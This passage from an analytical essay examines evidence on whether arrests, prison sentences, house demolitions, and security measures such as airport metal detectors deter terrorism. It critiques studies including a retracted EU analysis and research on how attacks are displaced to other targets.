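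The European figures for 2024 and 2025 show why the table should be applied to one movement at a time. In 2024 the member states reported 58 attacks, of which 34 were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025). In 2025 the total fell to 45 and completed attacks fell to 22, a pattern that fits the first row of the table. But the number of jihadist plots stayed at 24, and completed ones rose from 6 to 9. Deterrence of jihadists does not appear to have grown stronger, and the police stopped 63 percent of their plots, down from 75 percent. With numbers this small, the three additional completed attacks could also be due to chance.

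It is also easy to compare the wrong years. According to Nesser, jihadist attacks in Europe fell by about half in 2018 from the high numbers of 2016 and 2017, and many people concluded that the threat was disappearing along with the Islamic State's territory. The Combating Terrorism Center (2019), a research institute at West Point, pointed out that 2018 had more plotting than any year before 2015. That is a good reason not to relax, but 2018 belongs in the second row of the table only if it had more plots than 2017.

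### Doubtful plots

Counting plots requires more judgment than counting attacks. The public usually learns about a plot from officials or leaks early in an investigation. Nesser notes that little more may emerge until the trial, when the case can look quite different. He includes a foiled plot in his data only if there is good evidence for at least two of three things: who the plotters were, what they meant to attack, and what they had done to prepare. Researchers also can't count plots that intelligence agencies keep secret.

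The number of known plots also depends on how hard the police look. If they double their surveillance, they may find more plots even if the true number stays the same, and an analyst who trusted the count would move from the first row of the table to the second. Reporting practices can also create a false trend. Europol's published total fell from 120 attacks in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but the 2023 total included 26 attacks from 2021 and 2022 because France had reported three years of separatist attacks at once.

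The dates recorded for foiled plots can also distort tests of deterrence. START's *T2V Data Codebook*, which covers a newer dataset, sets a foiled plot's concluding date as the day of the first arrest. Suppose plotters began in January, the government announced heavier sentences in March and the police arrested the plotters in June. A before-and-after comparison using the June date would count the plot as one that the heavier sentences failed to deter, although the plotters had made their decision before the announcement.

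Officials with budgets to defend also have a reason to inflate the number of foiled plots. *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill 2011), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, credited those 39 successes overwhelmingly to intelligence and information-sharing policies of the Bush years. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011) reported that organizations studying federal terrorism prosecutions thought the government's claims of foiled plots were exaggerated. Nesser believes manipulation is probably not a very large problem in democracies, where other institutions check the security services.

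Some of the plots might not have existed without informants. In 12 of the American cases, the authorities knew of the plotters' intention from the start but let the plot run to the last stage. In most of those, undercover officers supplied a dummy weapon and waited for the plotter to try to use it or collect it. The FBI regards such cases as triumphs. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, which compares homicides with unsuccessful plots, reports that human rights and civil liberties groups disagree, suggesting that people who plot alongside informants may be quite unlike real terrorists.

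Plots uncovered through police stings are better evidence of intent than of capacity. A man who presses the button on a fake bomb was willing to kill, but this doesn't show that he could have found a real bomb, or that he would have looked for one if a stranger had not offered. Stings also make the count of plots depend partly on how many stings the police run. They may themselves deter other people, because anyone who has read about them has a reason to distrust an offer of help.

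### Ideas that nobody noticed

A person who considers an attack but drops the idea for fear of prison would probably never appear in a database. START's first stage begins when somebody communicates an intention, which this person may never do. Investigators can later reconstruct some abandoned plots, but they can't reconstruct an idea that nobody heard about.

Suppose 1,000 people in one country seriously consider an attack, and fear stops 900 of them before they tell anybody. The police stop 75 of the remaining 100, and 25 attack. In a second country, only 100 people seriously consider an attack, and fear stops none of them. The police again stop 75, and 25 attack. Researchers would record 100 plots in each country, with 75 percent of them foiled, although deterrence prevented as many as 900 plots in the first country and none in the second.

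A change in deterrence would be easier to see. If fear weakened in the first country and stopped only 800 people, the number of plots would double to 200. But plots in the second country would also double to 200 if the number of people considering an attack rose from 100 to 200, and the two counts would again be identical.

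## Do arrests, prison and killings deter attackers or only remove them?

An arrest can prevent attacks by removing the person arrested or by deterring others who hear about it. If a government jails 20 militants in the spring and there are few attacks that summer, either effect could be the reason.

Counting the prisoners helps a little in separating deterrence from removal. Suppose a movement has 100 active members, each of whom would carry out one attack in the coming year, and the police jail 20 of them. If the arrests have no effect on anyone else, 80 attacks will follow, so a fall from 100 to 80 is no sign of deterrence. If only 60 follow, fear may have stopped another 20, or the police may have caught a bomb-maker who supplied several cells. If 95 follow, the movement has probably replaced most of the prisoners, or anger over the arrests has brought in new members. In practice nobody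 knows how many attacks each prisoner would have carried out, so analysts can't do this subtraction with much confidence.

The answer affects how a state should use its prisons. If arrests work mainly through fear, a few well-publicized convictions might keep many people from violence, and the state could have fewer attacks and fewer prisoners. If arrests work only by removal, the state has to identify the dangerous people and hold them for as long as they remain dangerous, and jailing someone who would never have attacked prevents no attacks.

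### What a longer sentence can show

Criminologists have the same problem with burglars and robbers. In *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, Kessler and Levitt (1999) proposed separating the two effects by studying a law that lengthened sentences for people who would have gone to prison anyway. Suppose a repeat robber would have served four years under the old law and must serve nine under the new one. He would be in prison for the first four years under either law, so the longer sentence adds no incapacitation during that time. If the law reduces robberies in those years, it must have deterred somebody. From the fifth year on, he is in prison only because of the new law, so incapacitation can also reduce robberies.

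Kessler and Levitt applied this reasoning to California's Proposition 8, which voters passed in 1982. The law required longer sentences for repeat offenders for five kinds of serious crime, including robbery and the burglary of homes. It did not cover some related crimes, such as the burglary of other buildings and assault without a firearm. According to *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime* (1998), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, both groups of crimes had followed the national trend before the law. Afterwards, the covered crimes fell in California compared with the rest of the country, and the others did not.

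Kessler and Levitt estimated that the law reduced the covered crimes by 4 percent in the first year and 8 percent after three years. The reduction reached about 20 percent by the seventh year, according to NBER. Kessler and Levitt attributed the early decline to deterrence and thought that incapacitation probably explained part of the later growth in the effect. The size of the effect was less certain than this reasoning, since the abstract of their working paper had reported larger falls of more than 10 percent in the first year and 20 to 40 percent after three, measured against similar crimes that the law did not cover.

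Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, repeated the analysis with more complete crime data. They found that crime had started to fall before the law took effect and that the decline did not speed up afterwards. If they are right, California offers no evidence that the longer sentences deterred anyone. The method of reasoning from timing is still sound, since they disputed only the crime figures.

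Other research on crime gives more weight to the chance of punishment than to its length. Durlauf and Nagin concluded that there is very substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime, but that long mandatory sentences are hard to justify on grounds of deterrence. They emphasized the police, because nobody can go to prison without first being caught. Studies regularly find less crime where there are more police, and Durlauf and Nagin presume this is because people fear arrest. But more police also make more arrests, so some of the reduction could again come from removing offenders.

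Kessler and Levitt's method is hard to use on terrorism. An arrest takes a person off the streets the same day, so there is no early period in which only deterrence could reduce attacks. Changes in sentencing do provide such a period, but their effect is measurable only when the number of crimes is large. If a new law cut the 45 attacks that Europol listed for 2025 by 8 percent, there would be fewer than four attacks to detect as a reduction, while a count of 45 can easily vary by seven from one year to the next by chance.

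Researchers have also done little work on the question. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a survey of the available evaluations, found 70 studies. Fifty-eight were about policing, and relatively few about courts or prisons. Only 14 measured the number of terrorist incidents.

### Arrests and convictions in the European Union

Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues (2023) seemed to fill part of the gap by comparing 28 member states of the European Union from 2006 to 2021, using figures from Europol's annual reports. They concluded that a higher probability of arrest and conviction deterred terrorism, but that longer sentences did not and might even provoke more of it. The result was easy to accept because it was close to what criminologists already believed about ordinary crime.

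The reported effects were small. When the arrest rate (the number of arrests per attack) rose by 1 percent, the rate of attacks fell by 0.017 percent the following year. A 1 percent rise in the conviction rate preceded a fall of about 0.09 percent. Terrorism rose slightly after prosecutors charged a larger share of the people police had arrested.

Europol counted foiled plots as attacks, which had the advantage that police could not lower the total by stopping more plots at the last moment. A fall in the total therefore can't simply be the result of better disruption. It could still be the result of incapacitation, because someone imprisoned last year usually can't start a plot this year. Counting foiled plots also makes arrests and attacks rise together, since police who arrest a cell before it strikes add to both numbers.

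Sentence length was a better test of deterrence than arrests or convictions because, as in California, adding a year to the sentence of someone who is going to prison anyway imprisons nobody else at first. Wolfowicz and colleagues reported no deterrent effect for longer sentences, although they did report one for arrests and convictions. If their data had been sound, these results would have been some reason to think that European prisons prevent terrorism by removing people.

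The data were not sound. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce the results from the files that the researchers had made public, and found that the main outcome variable did not measure terrorism. It was supposed to be the number of attacks per 100,000 people after a mathematical transformation called the inverse hyperbolic sine:

asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)).

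Economists use this function because it behaves much like a logarithm for large values but also works when x is zero. If a country has no attacks, x is 0 and the result is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. Of the 420 combinations of country and year in the analysis, 305 had no attacks, so their values should all have been 0. Instead, they had 292 different values, all above zero. Across the whole dataset, the variable tended to be slightly lower where there were more attacks, so a policy that appeared to reduce it might have had no effect on terrorism or might have increased it.

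Fitzgerald asked the researchers how they had constructed this variable. They could not answer at the time, though two of them answered other questions about the article.

The study's measures of punishment had problems too. The arrest rate, defined as arrests per attack, can't be calculated for a year without attacks, and 301 of the 420 country-years for which the study needed it had no attacks. Where the rate did exist, it was rarely a probability, because one attack can lead to several arrests. If the police arrest all five people who carried out an attack, the rate is 500 percent. Belgium's rate for 2018 was 16,600 percent. In 134 of the 301 country-years without an attack, the police still arrested people for terrorism. Fitzgerald thinks these people were almost certainly suspects in attacks from earlier years, though some may have been accused of offenses such as recruiting or raising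 money, which Europol does not count as attacks.

Sentence length, the measure best suited to testing deterrence, had the worst gaps in the data. A country that convicts no terrorists in a given year has no average sentence for that year. Wolfowicz and colleagues appear to have entered zero in these cases, which made up 240 of the 420 country-years. Luxembourg therefore has an average sentence of zero years throughout, which wrongly implies that its courts would not imprison a convicted terrorist. Because countries without terrorism convictions usually have no attacks either, the zeros create a false association between short sentences and low terrorism. Wolfowicz and colleagues also entered zeros for Britain in 2021, when it no longer appeared in Europol's figures because it had left the EU, although British police arrested 169 people for terrorism offenses that year.

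By Fitzgerald's count, at most 180 of the 420 observations had real values for every variable, so at least 57 percent depended on numbers that the researchers had filled in without saying so. He then tried to reproduce their simplest model in two ways, first with rates calculated from the published formulas, then with unexplained variables from the files that he suspected were behind the published results. Finally, he ran his own check on the 180 usable observations. The table gives the estimated effect of each measure on the next year's terrorism, where a negative number means less terrorism.

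| Measure | Published estimate | Reproduction with published formulas | Reproduction with unexplained variables | Fitzgerald's own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | −0.018 | 0.00001 | −0.003 | −0.011 |
| Charges | 0.016 | −0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Convictions | −0.113 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.035 |
| Sentence length | 0.012 | 0.0002 | −0.00001 | 0.0008 |
| Observations | 420 | 112 | 420 | 180 |

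Every estimate in the two reproductions was at least 77.7 percent smaller than the published one. In Fitzgerald's own check, none of the four effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so chance could easily have produced them. The estimate for charges came closest. Its P-value was 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but testing four measures makes it more likely that at least one will have a low P-value by chance, and the standard correction raised it to 0.171.

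In this last check, Fitzgerald removed the invented zeros, but he also measured arrests, charges, convictions and attacks per 100,000 people and adjusted for permanent differences between countries. The estimates in the last column are therefore in different units from the others, and the check cannot show how much of the change came from the missing data alone. With only 180 observations of a rare event, it might also miss a modest effect. It shows that the original study had not established that arrests reduce terrorism in Europe, but leaves open whether they do.

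*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the study, later published a version of the critique, which Fitzgerald dates to 2026. When the critique appeared online, Fitzgerald announced the retraction of the original article. Readers may still find the article's conclusions without a warning, because the Hebrew University's research catalogue has carried the abstract without mentioning a retraction.

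### What monthly figures from Israel can show

Israel has had many more attacks than most European countries, so researchers there can look for monthly effects. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) analyzed 177 months between 2009 and 2023. It reports that incarceration "consistently acts as a deterrent to terrorism" and that injuring offenders does too. It found no significant effect for "neutralization", which apparently means killing them.

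The study used vector autoregression, which predicts each of several series of numbers from the past values of all of them. For example, an analyst might predict May's attacks from the attacks and incarceration figures of the preceding months. If including the incarceration figures improves the forecast, and more incarceration tends to come before fewer attacks, the analyst can conclude that incarceration helps predict future violence. This is better than noticing that two lines on a graph move in opposite directions, because the method accounts for how violent the previous months already were.

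The analysis does not separate deterrence from incapacitation. Suppose Israel imprisons 50 more people in April and there are five fewer attacks in May. Perhaps five of the prisoners would have attacked in May, or all 50 were harmless but their imprisonment frightened five other people out of attacking. The monthly figures and the results of the analysis would be the same in either case. The army may also make its largest waves of arrests when violence is at its peak, so that some of the violence would have died down anyway. Including past attacks in the forecast only partly corrects for this.

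The result for injuries is even harder to treat as evidence of deterrence. The abstract describes injuries as "reducing human capacities", which is incapacitation, so calling the effect deterrence stretches the word. Neither deterrence nor incapacitation easily explains the lack of an effect for killings, since a dead attacker is gone for good and death is presumably at least as frightening as prison. Many of the dead may have been people whom soldiers or police shot during an attack and who were unlikely to have carried out another. Others may have expected to die, and anger over the killings could have cancelled out any fear they caused. Some researchers have studied how militants behave under the threat of targeted killing, which can reveal more about deterrence than a count of the dead.

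Reoffending among former prisoners provides a slightly better test. In 2020, Badi Hasisi and colleagues reported that people in Israel who had served longer sentences for terrorism offenses were less likely to commit another. Incapacitation doesn't explain this, because prison can't physically stop people from reoffending after their release. Longer sentences may have made former prisoners more afraid of going back, but they were also older when released and had had more time to lose interest. A study of former prisoners can't show whether sentences deter people who have never been to prison.

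In a 1996 study of the Palestine Liberation Organization, Le Vine and Salert found that the group carried out slightly fewer attacks outside Israel when there were more arrests per attack. The data included between 11 and 17 arrests a year. Dividing arrests by attacks can produce this pattern by itself. If the police make 12 arrests every year while attacks fall from 12 to 6, the arrest rate doubles from one to two per attack. An analyst might conclude that the higher arrest rate halved the attacks, even though the number of arrests never changed. Comparing attacks with the previous year's arrest rate weakens this effect but doesn't always remove it, because years with few attacks often follow one another.

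### Prison populations around the world

In *Imprisonment and Terrorism*, Bove and Böhmelt compared each country's total prison population with its number of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, across most of the world from 1970 to 2017. They adjusted for wealth, population, democracy, trade, wars and permanent differences between countries. Countries tended to have slightly fewer attacks the year after their prison population grew. The association was clear for domestic terrorism but too weak to distinguish from chance for international attacks.

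By their estimate, a 1 percent increase in prisoners goes with about 0.017 percent fewer attacks, so a country that doubled its prison population could expect attacks to fall by only about 1 percent the next year. They cite earlier estimates for ordinary crime that are up to about 40 times as large, with as much as 0.7 percent less crime for each 1 percent increase in prisoners. One reason for the difference may be that they counted all prisoners, most of whom are held for offenses such as theft or drug dealing. Imprisoning more people for those offenses would probably remove few terrorists.

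Bove and Böhmelt name both deterrence and incapacitation as possible explanations and describe their evidence as correlational. They also discuss how prison might increase terrorism. New inmates often join a group for protection, and in a crowded, violent prison extremists may run that group. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the Paris attacks of 2015, was drawn to the jihadist cause in prison, and some of his former prison mates took part in the attack on Brussels airport in March 2016. Bove and Böhmelt stress that very few radicalized inmates go on to commit violence. Still, an arrest may prevent attacks for the length of a sentence and make them more likely afterwards, and a study that follows each country from one year to the next could easily miss the second effect.

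A worldwide average can also hide large differences between countries. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compared Canada and Sweden, two wealthy democracies with similar criminal justice systems, using a model that estimates whether the next incident becomes more or less likely after an arrest. It found that arrests affected the later risk of extremist violence differently in each country. If results from Canada don't apply to Sweden, there is even less reason to expect findings from Israel to apply to either, because the Israeli army governs much of the population that attackers come from.

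### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

Deterrence and incapacitation should both reduce attacks, so studies that find an increase are in some ways easier to interpret. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte, 2009) estimates whether the risk of a new attack rose or fell after each of six measures that Britain took against republican militants between 1969 and 1992.

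The measures were very different. In July 1970 the army imposed a curfew on the Falls Road area of Belfast while soldiers searched houses for weapons. In August 1971 the authorities began to intern suspects without trial. In July 1972, in Operation Motorman, thousands of soldiers retook neighborhoods in Belfast and Londonderry that militants had barricaded against the police and army. In the mid-1970s, under a policy called criminalization, the government stopped giving newly convicted militants a special status in prison and treated them as ordinary criminals. The last two measures were ambushes by special forces, who killed eight members of the Irish Republican Army at Loughall in 1987 and three in Gibraltar in 1988.

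Only Operation Motorman preceded a significant fall in the risk of attacks, a result that supports deterrence. Three other measures preceded an increase, which supports backlash, and two made no clear difference. While the research was under way, LaFree said in Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Effectiveness of Efforts to Deter Terrorism* (2006) that "deterrence by itself hasn't worked very well in practice," and he wanted governments to consider the risk of backlash when planning their strategies.

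The study counted any fall in attacks as support for deterrence, but attacks can also fall because militants are less able to carry them out. Before Operation Motorman, the study's one success, militants could store weapons and build bombs in barricaded neighborhoods that the police could not reach. Once soldiers had occupied the streets, attacking would have been harder even for militants who were no more afraid than before. The operation's success could therefore be due to incapacity, deterrence by denial or both.

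The increases are evidence against the measures as a whole, but they do not show that nobody was deterred. Internment jailed hundreds of people and must have frightened some others. Attacks may still have increased because new recruits and angrier militants outnumbered the people it jailed or scared. Violence might also have increased anyway. Governments tend to take drastic steps when a conflict is getting worse, so a measure can look like the cause of an escalation that had already begun. This applies more to internment, which Britain introduced as the conflict was growing, than to the ambushes of the late 1980s.

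### Punishing the family of a dead attacker

A suicide bomber dies in his attack, so the state cannot incapacitate him afterwards. Israel has often demolished the home of the bomber's family, which hurts his relatives but leaves other potential attackers as free and well equipped as before. If fewer people then volunteer for suicide attacks, they, or the relatives who might restrain them, probably fear the same punishment. House demolitions are therefore a better test of deterrence than arrests, which always remove someone.

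Demolishing an attacker's family home is also a test of whether states can deter people who are willing to die. If an attacker thinks he will die, prison adds nothing to the harm he expects (C in the earlier notation), but the loss of his parents' house does if he cares what happens to them.

In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015), Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor used records of house demolitions and suicide attacks during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, to compare places and periods with more and fewer demolitions. After the Israeli army demolished houses as a punishment, the number of suicide attacks fell immediately and significantly. The effect faded with time and was weaker farther from the demolished houses.

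The fading effect fits deterrence better than incapacitation. Fear may wear off as people stop talking about a demolition, whereas a prisoner remains out of action until his release. But the evidence does not fully separate the two. Some punitive demolitions targeted operatives who had helped organize attacks, and Israel might also have arrested or killed them. The army also had to send troops to destroy a house, and their presence, along with any searches or roadblocks, could have disrupted nearby plots for a few weeks, which would also produce a local effect that soon faded.

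For comparison, the same study also covers what the army called precautionary demolitions. The army destroyed these houses because of where they stood, for example when militants could use them as cover for shooting, regardless of what the owners had done. The number of suicide attacks rose significantly after these demolitions.

Punitive and precautionary demolitions both destroyed homes and caused anger, but only the punitive ones gave people a reason not to attack. A man who knew that the army would destroy his parents' house if he became a bomber could protect it by not becoming one. If the army was going to destroy the house as a precaution because it overlooked a road, he could do nothing to save it, and its loss gave him a new grievance. Trager and Zagorcheva identified this problem when they argued that deterrence requires an offer as well as a threat.

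Benmelech and his colleagues concluded more broadly that selective violence works against terrorist groups and indiscriminate violence backfires. Their evidence that selective violence works covers only one tactic in one conflict, and the effect did not last. It also does not establish whether punitive demolitions reduced violence in the long run. A child who watches soldiers destroy his home might join a militant group ten years later, and a study of attacks during a single uprising would not capture this.

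The policy also faces serious legal objections. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing people in occupied territory for offenses they did not personally commit, and Article 53 forbids an occupying power to destroy private property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israel relies on an emergency regulation that Britain introduced in 1945, when it governed Palestine. Israel's Supreme Court has generally allowed the demolitions on the grounds that they are meant to deter future attackers, not to punish the family. That justification depends on whether the demolitions deter attacks.

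The moral objection to demolitions applies whether or not they deter attacks. Parents and younger children lose their home for something that a son or brother did, often without their knowledge, and the threat influences him only because he expects them to suffer. Supporters reply that demolitions may save the lives of bus passengers who are just as innocent, and that a house is a smaller loss than a life. But the same reasoning could justify imprisoning the relatives, or even killing them, if that deterred more people. Anyone who rejects those measures accepts that it is wrong to harm some people for the sake of deterrence, however well it works.

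In 2005 Israel's army stopped punitive house demolitions after a military committee questioned whether their deterrent effect outweighed the hatred they caused. The government resumed regular demolitions in 2014, after Palestinian militants kidnapped and murdered three Israeli teenagers in the West Bank.

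## Do screening, guards and barriers deter attacks or move them elsewhere?

Governments can also try to deter attackers without hurting anyone, by making an attack likely to fail. Airports screen passengers, soldiers stand outside embassies, and cities put steel posts along pavements to keep vehicles away from crowds. These are standard examples of deterrence by denial, although some writers also include a society's resilience after an attack, and others would separate denial from deterrence. Attacks at a protected place are fairly easy to count, but finding out whether the people who stayed away attacked somewhere else is much harder.

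### How a checkpoint could deter

Earlier sections compared the harm attackers expect with p × B, where p is their estimate of the chance of success and B is the value of success. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses a version in which attackers suffer harm, F, only if they fail. They attack when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × F. Suppose B is 100, F is 60 and p is 0.5. The expected gain of 50 exceeds the expected loss of 30, so they attack. If a new checkpoint lowers p to 0.3, the expected gain falls to 30 and the expected loss rises to 42, so they hold back, although the penalty for hijacking has not changed.

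Attackers act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. The University at Buffalo (2025) described an experiment in which volunteers played attackers choosing between two targets. In each round they read an official statement, which they knew might be false, about where the defender had placed security. They then reported which targets they thought were protected and which, if either, they would attack. They were more likely to attack a target they believed was unprotected. When they learned that the defender valued one target more, they assumed it was the protected one, even if nobody had told them so. The volunteers had no cause to fight for and risked nothing like prison, so the experiment is better evidence that beliefs about security influence the choice of target than that security would stop a committed group.

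### Eight attacks prevented, five moved

Suppose a country has 30 attacks a year, 10 at airports and 20 elsewhere. It introduces strict airport screening, and the next year there are 2 attacks at airports and 25 elsewhere. If nothing else changed, the screening prevented eight attacks at airports, but five of them happened elsewhere instead. The airport authority can report that attacks fell by 80 percent, although attacks across the country fell by only 10 percent, from 30 to 27.

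Deaths may not change in proportion to attacks. If an airport attack kills ten people on average and an attack elsewhere kills four, eight fewer airport attacks and five more elsewhere mean 80 fewer deaths at airports and 20 more elsewhere, so total deaths fall by 60. If the attacks elsewhere kill 20 people each, they add 100 deaths and the total rises by 20. The total stays the same when a displaced attack is 1.6 times as deadly as an airport attack.

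A careful analyst could easily miss the five attacks that moved. A drop from 10 attacks to 2 is large enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance, but a count of 20 often varies by four or five from year to year by chance. The analyst could therefore correctly report that airport attacks fell significantly and that attacks elsewhere did not rise significantly, and a reader might conclude that none had moved. The five attacks are even harder to detect if they are spread over many kinds of target, because an analyst who checks railway stations, hotels and markets separately may find only one extra attack in each.

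Screening at an airport may also keep plotters away from the railway station next to it, if they don't know how far the new security extends. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, and an analyst who looked only at the airport would underestimate what the screening had achieved. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a study of attacks by environmental and animal rights extremists, observes that only criminologists had examined displacement or diffusion thoroughly.

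Even the net reduction of three attacks may not be due to deterrence. The guards might have caught three armed men at the checkpoint, which is disruption, or three groups might have postponed their attacks until they find a way past it.

### Which decision did the measure change?

*Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009), a RAND paper, is the most direct attempt to fit displacement into a theory of security. It describes "risk transfer", the possibility that deterring an attack on one target increases the danger to another, which the defender may value just as highly. It also distinguishes strategic, operational and tactical deterrence. In the usual military sense of these words, a strategic decision would be whether to use terrorism at all, an operational one which attack to prepare, and a tactical one how to carry it out.

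In the airport example, the plotters behind the five displaced attacks changed their operational plans but kept their strategy. Only giving up violence because of the screening would have been a strategic change. A tactical change might not even take attackers away from the airport, because a checkpoint can make an aircraft safer and still leave a crowd of passengers waiting in front of it. The bombers who struck Brussels airport in March 2016 set off their explosives in the departure hall, which people could enter without passing through security.

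Morral and Jackson also offer a framework for comparing how well different security systems deter attacks. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, they think counterterrorism policies deter chiefly by changing how terrorists see the benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty of an attack. An agency could use this framework to choose between posting guards permanently at one entrance and moving them unpredictably among four. Plotters can study where permanent guards stand and use another entrance, but they can't be sure of avoiding guards who move. The agency might reasonably prefer to move the guards even if it doesn't know how many people are planning attacks.

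Ranking systems requires less information than estimating how many attacks they prevent. A ranking can help an agency decide how to spend a fixed budget, but not whether the budget is worth spending, since the better of two systems may still deter nobody.

Any such ranking also goes out of date. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, had already warned against treating the terrorist threat as static, because violent groups change their behavior when defenses get in their way. Plotters may eventually work out a pattern in how the guards move, or learn to look like people the guards rarely stop.

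### Metal detectors and what followed them

The best-known test of displacement concerns airport metal detectors. Hijackers seized or tried to seize 39 flights from US airports in 1969, according to Dugan and her colleagues. Many wanted to go to Cuba, and others wanted money. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackers made only two attempts that year.

In 1978, the economist William Landes used the pattern of hijackings up to 1972 to estimate how many there would have been from 1973 to 1976 without mandatory screening and with no change in the chance that a hijacker would be caught. Dugan and her colleagues report that he concluded there would have been between 41 and 67 hijackings in addition to the 11 that occurred. His estimate counts only hijackings, so it doesn't show what people deterred from hijacking did instead.

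In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack when a policy made one kind harder. They used quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 on several kinds of transnational terrorism (broadly, terrorism that involves more than one country). They applied vector autoregression, as did the later study of monthly figures from Israel, and tested whether each series changed after a policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased.

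The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, reports that for every hijacking the detectors prevented, there was one more complex attack of another kind, such as a kidnapping. If that is right, the detectors changed the kinds of attacks terrorists carried out without reducing the total number.

Fortifying embassies had a similar effect. Enders and Sandler found that it reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Walls protect ambassadors only while they are inside the embassy, and they sometimes have to leave. NSF, the US science agency that funded some of this research, reports Sandler's conclusion that there may have been fewer incidents but more casualties. In the airport example, too, fewer attacks kill more people.

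The evidence for displacement is strong enough that a fall in hijackings alone is not enough to show that terrorism fell. But the timing of the increase in other attacks does not prove that would-be hijackers carried them out. In Argentina, for example, guerrillas were kidnapping foreign executives for ransom in 1973, and they would probably have done so regardless of security at American airports.

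It would also be wrong to combine the two studies and conclude that 41 to 67 kidnappings and assassinations replaced the hijackings Landes thought screening had prevented. Enders and Sandler studied terrorists, while Landes studied mainly American hijackings, and a hijacker who only wanted to get to Havana had little reason to turn to kidnapping or assassination when screening stopped him.

### Did terrorist hijackers respond?

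Dugan and her colleagues therefore separated terrorist hijackings from the rest. They collected data on 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and analyzed the 826 up to 1985 for which they had detailed information. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. They used the number of days between attempts to estimate how the rate of new attempts changed after each of several policies.

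The table shows their estimates for the measures of early 1973, converted from the coefficients of their model into percentages.

| Hijacking attempts | Number analyzed | Change in rate after February 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | Yes |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| From other countries | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | Yes |
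| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |

Dugan and her colleagues concluded that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings, but their figures don't justify so firm a conclusion. The best estimate is that terrorist attempts fell by almost half. With only 123 cases, the margin of error runs from a fall of 76 percent to a rise of 17 percent, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. They acknowledge that the difference in results between terrorists and other hijackers is weak, and it could easily be due to chance.

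Geography may explain much of the remaining difference. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where metal detectors came first and hijackings fell most steeply. Other countries introduced detectors later and at different times. The estimate for terrorists is almost identical to the estimate for all flights from other countries. The latter was statistically significant because it was based on more than four times as many cases. So terrorists may have responded about as much as other hijackers at the same airports.

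The study also can't show which measure worked. The United States installed the detectors on January 5, 1973, signed an agreement with Cuba on February 3 to return hijackers or put them on trial, and required police at passenger checkpoints from February 5. The detectors and police made a hijacking less likely to succeed, while the agreement threatened hijackers with punishment. Dugan and her colleagues had to treat all three as one policy because they came so close together.

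In January 1972 the US government ordered airlines to screen passengers more strictly. The rate of hijackings from American airports did not fall, although it did in other countries, where the rule did not apply. Dugan and her colleagues suggest that potential hijackers may not have noticed the stricter screening, whereas everybody could see a metal detector. That would be consistent with deterrence, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell abroad. Something else was probably affecting hijackings at the time, and it may have affected the results for 1973 too.

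It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to deterrence. The US aviation authorities counted a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the security gate, so the figures would have excluded both people caught with guns at the new metal detectors and people who stayed at home because they had heard about the detectors. Dugan and her colleagues say that they do not separate these two groups.

Catching one hijacker may also have discouraged others. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper hijacked an airliner, collected $200,000 and escaped by parachute, and a series of similar hijackings followed. A 1986 study by Robert Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts on average, while failed ones led to none. Dugan and her colleagues estimated that the chance of a hijacking from an American airport succeeding fell from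 30 percent to 5 percent after February 1973. Checkpoints that made hijackings fail would therefore have removed the examples that others copied. This would be deterrence by denial even if the hijacker who was caught didn't know about the detector.

### Moving to another country

Attacks may also move to other countries, where the government that deterred them has little reason to count them. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) models terrorism as a network of routes from the countries where plots begin to the wealthy countries they target. If the United States deterred attacks on itself and the total number of plots stayed the same, the model predicts that attacks would increase sharply in most other wealthy countries. This assumes that no plotter gives up, so the prediction shows how large displacement could be.

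A study summarized by START tested whether the security measures introduced after September 11, 2001 had shifted attacks from American targets at home to American targets abroad, and found that they had not. According to the study, this was because most foreign groups hostile to the United States had not depended on attacking inside the country, so the new measures did little to disrupt them. A lack of displacement can mean that a measure deterred people completely, or that it blocked very few attacks.

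### What ordinary crime can show

Criminologists can run experiments that terrorism researchers can't. A police force might list 40 high-crime street corners and randomly choose 20 for extra patrols. Because the choice is random, a later difference in crime between the two groups is unlikely to come from the police having picked the more dangerous corners. Researchers can also count crimes in the surrounding streets to see whether offenders have moved there.

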